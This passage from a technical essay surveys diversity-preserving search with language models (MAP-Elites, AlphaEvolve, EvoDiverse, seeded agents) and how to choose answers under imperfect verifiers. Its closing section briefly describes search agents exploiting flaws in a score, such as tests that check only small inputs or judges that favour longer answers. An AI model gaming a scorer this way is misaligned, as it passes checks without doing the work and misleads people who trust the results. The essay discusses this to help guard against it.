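Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. The grid's features were connection cost and modularity, the degree to which a network's connections form separate groups. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary search that selected only for accuracy, even when comparing only the best network from each method. The researchers also traced the ancestors of four randomly chosen networks from the final grid and found that lines of descent often passed through many regions of the grid.

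A line of descent shows the route a search took but doesn't prove that the detour was necessary. Mouret and Clune cite stronger evidence from a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell. Mouret and Clune's own results come from a preliminary draft.

Novelty search is the extreme case because it ignores the score altogether. It favours solutions that behave differently from those it has already seen, and stops when one of them solves the problem. According to Mouret and Clune, it can beat score-driven search on deceptive problems but works poorly when there are very many possible behaviours. Presumably it then keeps finding new but useless behaviours.

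### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Language models suit this kind of search because they can make sensible changes to a program, whereas older methods relied on random edits or hand-written rules. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, kept several separate populations of programs, called islands, so that one early success could not take over all of them. In the same year, Bradley and colleagues' *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* applied the grid to creative writing. A language model both wrote the texts and judged their quality and kind.

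FunSearch evolved one short function at a time and used millions of samples from a model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole files and can work with thousands of samples. It stores programs in a database inspired by MAP-Elites and islands, and includes some of them, with their scores, when it prompts the model for a new one. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

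These successes do not show that the grid or the islands helped. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, results got clearly worse on both problems they tested. But that change stopped the model from learning anything from earlier programs, and they did not test removing only the parts that preserve variety.

The AlphaEvolve paper reports that asking the system to improve several scores at once often improved the one that mattered. The researchers suggest that variety may help here, because programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently and so give the model more varied examples.

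### Testing the parts separately

Rejecting near-copies is a simple way to preserve variety. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that rejects a new program if its embedding similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.95. On circle packing, this clearly beat accepting every program, and adding a language model to judge novelty helped little.

More elaborate measures did badly in a much larger test. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, examined the parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They compared 30 sets of search rules on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million generated programs. Their baseline always modifies the best program so far, which should cause variety to collapse.

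For each set of rules, the team estimated the chance that its best results would beat the baseline's on at least seven of the 12 combinations:

- The strongest rules modified the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program, however bad, 20% of the time. Their estimated chance was 91%.
- The full OpenEvolve design, with a MAP-Elites grid and islands, had a chance of 3%, the lowest of all.

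Even the 91% was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The 3% reflects more than the grid and islands, because the full design also makes fewer changes per round, runs for more rounds, and puts extra programs in the prompt. The runs were short, at 160 to 1,600 programs each, and a grid may need longer runs to show a benefit. A grid is still worth comparing with occasionally revisiting an old program, which takes one line of code.

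In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found something similar with stronger models. In their simplest multi-round method, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran successfully, and writes another batch. The selection ignores scores, so programs that do well early get no advantage. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, and plain repeated sampling did so on four. The team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck.

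The prompt may matter more than the search rules. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes hints, such as putting larger circles in the middle. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

### Starting broad, then cutting

A developer can also reduce variety on purpose. Gupta and colleagues simulated a plan that starts 12 runs with different search rules and keeps the best five after a quarter of a run, the best two after half and the best one after three-quarters. This plan uses as much computation as five complete runs.

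| Use of the same budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five runs with one randomly chosen set of rules | 82.5% |
| Five runs of the baseline | 84.4% |
| Five runs with different rules, none cut short | 84.5% |
| Twelve runs with different rules, cut to five, two and one | 85.8% |

Starting runs with different rules added almost nothing to the baseline's score until the weak runs were also cut. Cutting works only if early scores predict final ones. After a tenth of a run, the correlation between current and final scores ranged from zero to 0.47, but by the halfway point it was above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 model-problem combinations. A developer applying this to seeds should therefore let every seed run for a while before dropping any.

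### Different models as islands

Separate populations can still end up alike if the same model writes all the programs. Gensyn's *DEI* gives each population its own model and tests this in Core War, a game in which short programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. Each model keeps its own MAP-Elites grid and sends its best program to the others after every round.

With the same total number of model calls, four different models filled 80.6% of the grid and reached a QD-score of 45.9. Four copies of one model filled 59.0% and scored 29.9, while a single copy filled 63.0% and scored 20.5. The four copies therefore found better programs than the single copy, but no more kinds of program.

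The best individual programs improved less consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5's best score against human-written opponents was 0.54 when it worked among copies of itself and 0.70 in the mixed group, possibly because it received programs from stronger models there. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best score rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Hot and cold populations

A good idea can't spread between islands that never exchange programs, but islands that exchange them freely become alike. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems with EvoDiverse, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*.

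EvoDiverse runs a "cold" population that strongly favours good scores and a "hot" one that accepts worse ones. Temperature here mainly means how strict the selection is, not how randomly the model picks tokens. The populations can also use different prompts. In molecule design, the hot prompt instructs the model to propose new structures and the cold prompt instructs it to refine known good ones, so the method includes a form of seeding.

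From time to time, the software proposes swapping a hot candidate for a cold one. If h is a candidate's error, it accepts the swap with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; e^{-\xi(\beta_{\text{cold}}-\beta_{\text{hot}})(h_{\text{hot}}-h_{\text{cold}})}\right\}$$

where the two β values set how strict each population's selection is. A hot candidate that is better than the cold one always moves across. A worse one sometimes does. If ξ(β_cold − β_hot) is 2, a hot candidate whose error is 0.5 higher has a 37% chance, and one whose error is 2 higher has a 2% chance. The software adjusts ξ during the run to keep the overall rate of swaps roughly steady, for example between 30% and 50%. Strong candidates thus tend to collect in the cold population, while unusual ones survive in the hot one.

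On circle packing, with 1,000 programs per method, the results were as follows. Variety is a word-based measure.

| Method | Best total of radii | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations with frequent exchange | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two populations with no exchange | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

The isolated populations were almost as varied as EvoDiverse but had the worst result, so variety was not enough on its own. However, three of the four methods scored below 2.541, which the easy arrangement of five rows of five gives, and EvoDiverse beat that by only 0.005. Plain repeated sampling reached 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' test. That test used a different model, so the comparison is not direct, but it shows that all four searches stopped far from the best answer.

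EvoDiverse's results were more encouraging in the other tests, though uneven. In a search for molecules that might block a protein called JNK3, the ten best varied candidates had an average score of 0.74 with EvoDiverse, 0.71 with two isolated populations and 0.66 with one. Raising the model's sampling temperature instead lowered the average to 0.59. For a second protein, the isolated populations did best, scoring 0.85 against EvoDiverse's 0.82. In a search for equations that fit scientific data, EvoDiverse's best equations were more accurate than the alternatives' in all four fields tested. In physics, for example, its accuracy score was 0.41, against 0.30 for one population with a higher sampling temperature and 0.28 for isolated populations.

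Wang, Shojaee and colleagues point out that each extra population leaves fewer evaluations for the others. This dilution matters most when the budget is small.

### What a score leaves out

Wen and colleagues object to evolutionary rules for a different reason. The rules select ideas by score alone, regardless of why an idea failed. Suppose a training method scores badly because its gradients, the signals used to adjust the model, grew far too large. Evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training log could lower the learning rate, run the method again and perhaps get a strong result. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend improving the agents' ability to decide what to try next, which should also improve as language models do.

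They list this among the lessons from their development runs but give no measurements. The objection also applies less to MAP-Elites than to a search that keeps only the best attempt, because a badly implemented idea can survive in its own cell, though this helps only if someone finds the bug.

Reading the logs does not keep a team's attempts varied, either. Wen and colleagues' agents could diagnose their failures, but they still converged on a few families of methods when nobody assigned them directions. A developer could combine the two approaches by having software decide which directions stay open and agents work out why an attempt failed.

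### Sharing among agents

Agents that share findings can avoid repeating one another's failures. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for their agents to read the shared findings: a keyword search, a search tool for agents, and a full copy in each agent's workspace. The full copy worked best. With either search, agents mostly used keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. The comparison did not include agents that shared nothing, so it does not show how much sharing reduces variety.

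*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured variety among research proposals written by groups of agents. Each group discussed a topic and then wrote one proposal together. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics for every arrangement of agents. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. A set of 50 proposals would score 1 if they were all identical and 50 if they had nothing in common.

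Proposals varied more between groups of agents playing early-career researchers, which scored 8.08 for variety, than between groups playing experts from different fields, which scored 4.65. A judging model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Each group of experts may have contained many views and still settled on the same safe compromise as the others.

Chen, Tong and colleagues blame the lower variety on the combination of expertise and hierarchy, rather than on seniority alone. When all agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more variety than those playing juniors.

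In one study, going from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Two changes to the discussion did more to preserve variety. Having agents write down ideas before seeing anyone else's gave the most varied start, and splitting the group into subgroups kept the agents criticising one another for longer. However, subgroups seemed to reduce variety for o1-mini, the only model in the comparison built to reason at length, although its agents also had different roles. The study did not test whether any of the proposals would work.

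### When less communication helps

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in human communities, and *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) reviews this work. A community has transient diversity when it explores several theories for long enough to test them, then agrees on the best.

In models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists choose between methods with unknown success rates. In each round, they use the method they currently think best, see their own results and their neighbours', and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a run of bad luck makes everyone drop the better method, nobody tests it again or discovers the mistake. Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they did not return to the correct bacterial explanation until the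 1980s.

Communities with fewer connections reach the right answer more often in these models, because a misleading result does not reach everyone. Suppose a test of the better method misleads 30% of the time. If ten agents all rely on one shared test, there is a 30% chance that they all drop the method. If they work in five separate pairs and each pair runs its own test, the chance that every pair drops it is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. This takes five tests instead of one, and the agents take longer to agree.

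Stubbornness has a similar effect, since a scientist who clings to an unpopular theory keeps testing it. Moderate confirmation bias, the tendency to pay attention to evidence that fits one's beliefs, also helps in some models. But if scientists are too stubborn or too isolated, the community may never agree, and some members will keep using a worse method.

Wu and O'Connor also report that reducing communication improves the final answer only on hard problems, because nearly every community solves the easy ones. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one, groups of six had to build new technologies on top of earlier ones. Fully connected groups never discovered the most advanced technologies, while partly connected groups often did. In another, groups with less connected members did worse.

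Cutting communication also hides useful results along with misleading ones. In theory, a community does better if it shares everything and assigns a few members to keep testing the less promising options. This is hard to arrange among scientists, who choose their own topics, but a developer can tell two of ten agents to stay with an unpopular hypothesis until they find evidence against it. The best rules in Gupta and colleagues' test work in much the same way, returning to a random earlier program 20% of the time.

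For the ZooKeeper bug, each agent could investigate its own seed and write down what it found before reading anyone else's report. After that, the agents could share test results but not guesses. Learning that the missing write reached only server C would help every agent, whereas a guess like "it looks like the election code" could draw all ten to the wrong directory.

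## How do you choose the right result from attempts that disagree?

Parallel attempts often include a right answer that the user never receives because the selection method picks a wrong one. Seeding can make this happen more often. It adds coverage, but it also adds new kinds of wrong answer and makes majority voting, the selection method that takes the least compute, harder to interpret. How much the user benefits from the added coverage depends mostly on how often the verifier accepts wrong results.

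### The gap between coverage and the returned answer

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and tests could pick out the attempts that worked. On problems with no automatic check, choosing answers by majority vote or with reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving results after several hundred attempts, while coverage kept rising.

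Later work finds the same gap. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured it on maths problems. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, and Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, measured it for agents that search the web. (Lee, Yen and colleagues are not the team that compared strategy with phrasing.)

| Test | Attempts | One attempt | Majority vote | Best method tested | Coverage | Source |
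|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | up to 10,000 | 27% | 43% | – | 98% | Iyengar |
| BrowseComp, GLM-4.7-Flash | 8 | 27.4% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 58.7% | Lee, Yen and colleagues |
| BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-122B | 8 | 46.5% | 54.0% | 68.0% | 70.7% | Lee, Yen and colleagues |
| Three search benchmarks, two agents | 16 | 59.7% | 75.5% | 78.6% | 90.9% | Zhou and colleagues |

BrowseComp consists of obscure factual questions that take many searches to answer. In the last row, the gap grew as the number of attempts rose from two to 16, because coverage increased by 18.7 points and the accuracy of the vote by only 10.

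Choosing a single answer can preserve much of the extra coverage gained from seeding. Murali and colleagues gave each search agent a different first query, then had a model read all four attempts at a question and return one answer. The table averages their results over five sets of questions.

| Model | Gain in coverage (points) | Gain in accuracy of the returned answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1 | 5.2 |
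| Qwen3-8B | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 5.1 | 4.9 |

On average, about three-quarters of the extra coverage carried over to the final answers. But with Qwen3-8B, the seeded agents' final answer was right for 34.5% of questions, while at least one unseeded agent found the right answer for 38.5%. A perfect way of choosing among the unseeded attempts would therefore have helped this model more than seeding did.

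### When majority voting works

Self-consistency picks the most common answer, so it can be right even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose 40% of attempts give the right answer and the rest divide evenly among six wrong ones. Each wrong answer then gets only 10%, so with enough attempts the right answer is almost always the most common.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which voting does worse than a single attempt. A model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. As the number of attempts grows, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) approaches one, while the accuracy of voting approaches zero. With ten attempts, coverage is 89%, but the vote picks the right answer about 7% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt. The attempts are independent, so the failure does not come from agents influencing one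 another.

With more attempts, the accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting reaches such a limit and shows that weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises it, provided the reward model gives right answers higher scores on average.

Voting is still hard to beat on some problems. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared it with best-of-n, repeated revision and other methods on mathematics and science questions, and voting did best for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. This is probably because the models' most common answer was usually right. Voting also avoids verifier errors because it needs no verifier.

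### Why seeding may not help a vote

Wang and colleagues, who tested roles and coding instructions, explain why varied prompts can raise coverage without improving a vote. With unlimited attempts, coverage reaches 100% on a problem if the right answer has any chance of appearing. Voting succeeds only if the right answer is more likely than every other answer. Varied prompts tend to spread probability over more answers, which helps give the right answer some chance but doesn't necessarily make it the most likely.

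With M seeds that each get the same number of attempts, the expected share of votes for answer y is the average over the seeds:

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j(y)$$

In the earlier hard case, where one seed in five works half the time, the right answer's expected share of the votes is 10%. Each of the four wrong suspects gets 20% if the agents assigned to it blame it. The right answer can then at best tie, even though coverage with ten agents is 75%. If the wrong attempts scattered over dozens of answers, as they might on a maths problem, the right answer could win with 10%.

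Wang and colleagues found that ideas written by four different models raised coverage on MATH at 100 attempts from 73% to 79%. But when a majority vote chose the answer, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement over unseeded attempts.

Choosing a model by coverage alone can mean choosing the one that gives users fewer right answers. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 attempts per question with Qwen2.5-7B and with a version trained by reinforcement learning to search the web. The original model had higher coverage (58.6% to 52.1%) but did worse under a majority vote (38.1% to 45.1%). Training also nearly doubled the success rate of a single attempt, and the original model often produced attempts with no usable answer or evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

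### What agreement can show

When attempts are unseeded, the share that give an answer estimates how likely the model is to give it, which is a rough measure of the model's confidence. With assigned seeds, the share no longer measures this, because it also depends on how many agents the developer starts from each hypothesis. If the ZooKeeper team used two seeds about leader election instead of one, the election code would probably get about twice as many votes, without any new evidence against it.

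Agreement is still informative when it goes against the seeds. Suppose each of five suspects has a 20% chance of being the cause:

- An agent seeded with the shutdown code blames it 95% of the time if it is at fault and 50% of the time if it is not. Its report raises the chance that the shutdown code is at fault only from 20% to 32%.
- An agent seeded with the election code ends up blaming the shutdown code 40% of the time if it is at fault and 5% of the time if it is not. Its report raises the chance from 20% to 67%, and a second independent report like it raises it to 94%.

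A team should record each agent's starting hypothesis next to its answer, and give more weight to answers from agents that abandoned their starting hypothesis than to answers from agents that confirmed it.

In the NASA example, the unseeded agents agreed on a wrong award number, while three of the four seeded agents agreed on the right one. The seeded searches did not include an answer, so they did not determine the result. But all three successful searches were about funding, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

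Different seeds also cannot remove errors that come from the model itself. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes economic research in which one AI system proposes proofs and another tries to break them. It treats agreement between them as evidence, not proof, because both could accept the same flawed lemma. Ten seeded copies of one model are more exposed to this problem than two different systems.

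### Reading the attempts, not just the answers

Voting doesn't take into account how each agent reached its answer. Lee, Yen and colleagues built AggAgent, a model with tools for inspecting finished attempts. It retrieves all the final answers, searches individual attempts for keywords and reads the relevant passages, then writes its own answer. With eight attempts, this added 5.7% to the cost, whereas summarising every attempt first added 41%.

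AggAgent produced the "best method" results for BrowseComp in the table above. On the same benchmark, the simpler method of picking the answer whose agent reported the highest confidence gave GLM-4.7-Flash 51.3% accuracy, compared with 32.7% for the vote. But reported confidence had almost no relation to quality on long medical answers and research reports.

AggAgent writes a new answer, so it can sometimes combine partial findings from several wrong attempts into a correct one. When it used the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 to read GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts, AggAgent exceeded coverage on one benchmark. Coverage is therefore a strict upper limit only for methods that must return one of the existing answers.

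TRACE, from Zhou and colleagues, does return an existing answer. It is a small network that scores attempts in three steps:

1. It records every search an agent made and every passage the agent read.
2. It links passages that come from the same document, including passages in different attempts, and passes information along the links.
3. It scores each answer using the updated record of the attempt that produced it.

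The researchers trained it on about 2,700 questions with known answers. Its accuracy in the table, 78.6%, is 3.1 points above the vote's but 12.3 points below coverage. Without the links between attempts, its accuracy fell to 72.7%, below the vote's.

AggAgent averaged 68.9% in the same test, also below the vote, although it had clearly beaten voting in its own paper. The reader model probably explains much of this, since a model too weak to judge the evidence can do worse than a vote. Lee, Yen and colleagues had the same model make and read the attempts, while Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to read attempts by other models, including the much larger gpt-oss-120B. On simpler questions, replacing an older 14-billion-parameter reader with Qwen3-32B raised AggAgent's accuracy from 29.3% to 43.6%.

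Varied attempts may make this kind of choice easier. TRACE's advantage over voting was smaller when attempts read mostly the same passages. With the original Qwen2.5-7B, two attempts at a question shared about a third of their passages, and TRACE beat voting by 3.1 points. With the version trained with reinforcement learning, they shared 87%, and TRACE beat it by 0.7 points. However, the training changed more than the overlap, and nobody has tested TRACE on seeded attempts.

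False starting hypotheses could make the right result harder to choose. Lee, Yen and colleagues examined 19 expert questions that AggAgent got wrong even though at least one attempt had found the right answer. In most of them, AggAgent found the relevant evidence but misread it. A plausible wrong attempt misled it in only about a tenth of them, but none of the attempts had been seeded with a hypothesis. Agents that start from false hypotheses can build persuasive arguments for them, so this share might rise with seeding.

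### How a verifier's mistakes add up

Suppose exactly one of n attempts is right. The verifier accepts a right result 95% of the time and each wrong result with probability f, and the user picks one accepted result at random. The chance that the pick is right is

$$0.95 \times \frac{1-(1-f)^n}{nf}$$

| Wrong results accepted | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 19% |
| 1% | 91% | 75% |
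| 0.1% | 95% | 93% |

With fifty attempts and a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong results, about five wrong results pass alongside the right one. This assumes the forty extra attempts all fail, as they would if they started from useless seeds. They would only waste compute if the verifier were perfect, but with this one they also make the right result harder to pick out.

Iyengar proves a general formula for attempts that each succeed with probability p. If the verifier accepts right results with probability t, the chance that a random accepted result is right after n attempts, counting it as a failure when the verifier accepts nothing, is

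$$S_n = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

where s is the chance that one attempt passes. As n grows, S_n rises towards tp/s and no further. With p = 2%, t = 95% and f = 10%, the limit is 16%. More attempts cannot raise it, but a seed that raises p can.

The table uses a version of the formula for mixed attempts to show how verifier errors affect the three earlier cases, with ten agents and five seeds. Each cell gives the chance of returning a right result, first without seeds and then with them. The last two columns assume that the verifier accepts 95% of right results.

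| Case | Perfect verifier | Accepts 1% of wrong results | Accepts 10% of wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 18% → 75% | 17% → 70% | 12% → 50% |
| Easy | 99.9% → 93% | 99% → 89% | 90% → 70% |
| Truth not on the list | 18% → 5% | 17% → 4% | 12% → 3% |
| Average | 45% → 58% | 44% → 54% | 38% → 41% |

If the verifier accepts a tenth of wrong results, seeding still helps a great deal in the hard case. But in the easy case, the loss from seeding grows from 7 points to 20, because agents given wrong seeds produce wrong results that unseeded agents would not have produced. If the three cases are equally common, the average benefit of seeding falls from about 12 points to 3.

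A pass also deserves less trust when few attempts pass. Suppose a verifier accepts every right result and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the passes are false if half of all attempts pass, about 9% if 10% pass, and nearly half if only 2% pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves this pattern and finds it in practice, with more false passes on problems that needed more attempts. Seeding is most useful on these problems, so a lone success after many failures needs a closer check.

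False passes can also make further attempts do more harm than good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds a penalty for each wrong result that the user accepts, such as code with a hidden bug. If the penalty is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero. In the example with one right attempt and a 10% error rate, acting on the pick from ten attempts is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong result is less than 1.7 times the value of a right one. With fifty attempts, the penalty must be less than a quarter of that value, so acting on the pick from fifty diagnoses could be worse than making none if a wrong diagnosis does serious harm.

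### Proofs, tests, judges and scores

For proofs, a near-perfect checker such as Lean lets developers use many seeds and lose only compute. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express the intended theorem.

**Tests.** Test suites vary much more. Iyengar used a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests. On average, those original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler, so an error rate measured with last year's model may be far too low for this year's. The errors were also uneven across a set of programming contest problems, where the tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems and many for a few.

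Automatic checks can reject right results too. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common maths check that looks for the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number, and marks right answers in any other format as wrong. A seed that changes an agent's style could cause this error.

Model judges can be very lenient. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 maths problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, so it did not make the choice more accurate. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeats a shared mistake. The judges' errors overlapped less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There, with 64 attempts, using nine verdicts instead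 of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

Extra verdicts help if they raise the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Checking whether they do requires some problems whose answers are known.

Wang and colleagues report that varied prompts still help when a model judges the answers, but their test was easier than choosing one answer. On maths, they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten answers the judge rated highest was right. On programming, a solution had to pass only one of ten tests that the model had written.

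When a system returns the attempt with the highest measured score, its accuracy depends on whether the highest scores belong to right answers. It depends little on how well the score separates right from wrong answers on average. One combined score that Iyengar tested picked a right answer on 86% to 93% of the maths problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, the same score picked a right answer on only about 43%, fewer than a single judge did.

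A system should also be able to return nothing, as GRACE from Picariello and colleagues can and a majority vote cannot.

### Setting the number of attempts and the strictness of the check

How strict a check on the attempts should be depends on how many there are. Iyengar studied agents that fix software bugs, with a model judging each fix. With one attempt, rejecting fixes that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there were no others to use. A lenient check worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

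Iyengar's method chooses such settings from a small pilot on problems with known answers. It measures how often attempts succeed, how often the verifier is wrong, and how often different models fail on the same problems. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best setting in hindsight. Simple rules, such as always using the strongest model, each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

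Adding Gemma 7B to Llama 3 8B gained only 1.6 points on maths, because both models got stuck on many of the same problems. If their failures had been unrelated, the gain should have been 5 points.

The method could probably treat each reusable seed, such as a role or a coding instruction, as a separate kind of attempt. However, it does not account for near-identical answers to the same problem, and Iyengar tested it on mixtures of models, not seeds. A team with a single unusual bug has no pilot data, although it might be able to use its past bugs.

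If all accepted results are equally good, the search can stop at the first one that passes. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there gave about the same accuracy and saved 5% to 25% of the budget. For a seeded group, this means running the agents in batches, starting with the most promising seeds.

### When the search exploits the score

Choosing the highest score also favours lucky results. Suppose fifty training methods each have a true accuracy of 60%, and a team tests each one on its own random set of 100 questions. The highest of the fifty scores will average about 71%, but the method that earned it will average 60% on new questions. With ten methods, the highest score would average about 68%. A wider search therefore inflates the winning score even when it finds no better method.

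A wider search also finds more flaws in the score itself. One agent might notice that a test checks only small inputs, and another that a judge prefers longer answers. Different starting hypotheses make this more likely because they lead agents to look where identical agents would not. In theory, the true quality of best-of-n results can also stop improving as n grows when the verifier is imperfect and the model rarely produces good answers, according to a survey in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*.

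The winner therefore needs a test on data that the search didn't use. This removes the effect of luck, but it won't expose a method that can fool the same scorer on any data. To catch that, the team needs a different kind of measurement or a person who examines what the winning method does.

For the ZooKeeper bug, the team could group the ten reports by the code they blame, which might leave five diagnoses to check. It could then write a script that restarts the servers in the order that caused the fault, and ask for a fix for each diagnosis. A fix to the election code might pass this test only because it changes which server wins in that sequence. The team should therefore run every fix that passes on restart sequences that no agent has seen, and reject all five diagnoses if the servers' data still diverges with every one of these fixes.
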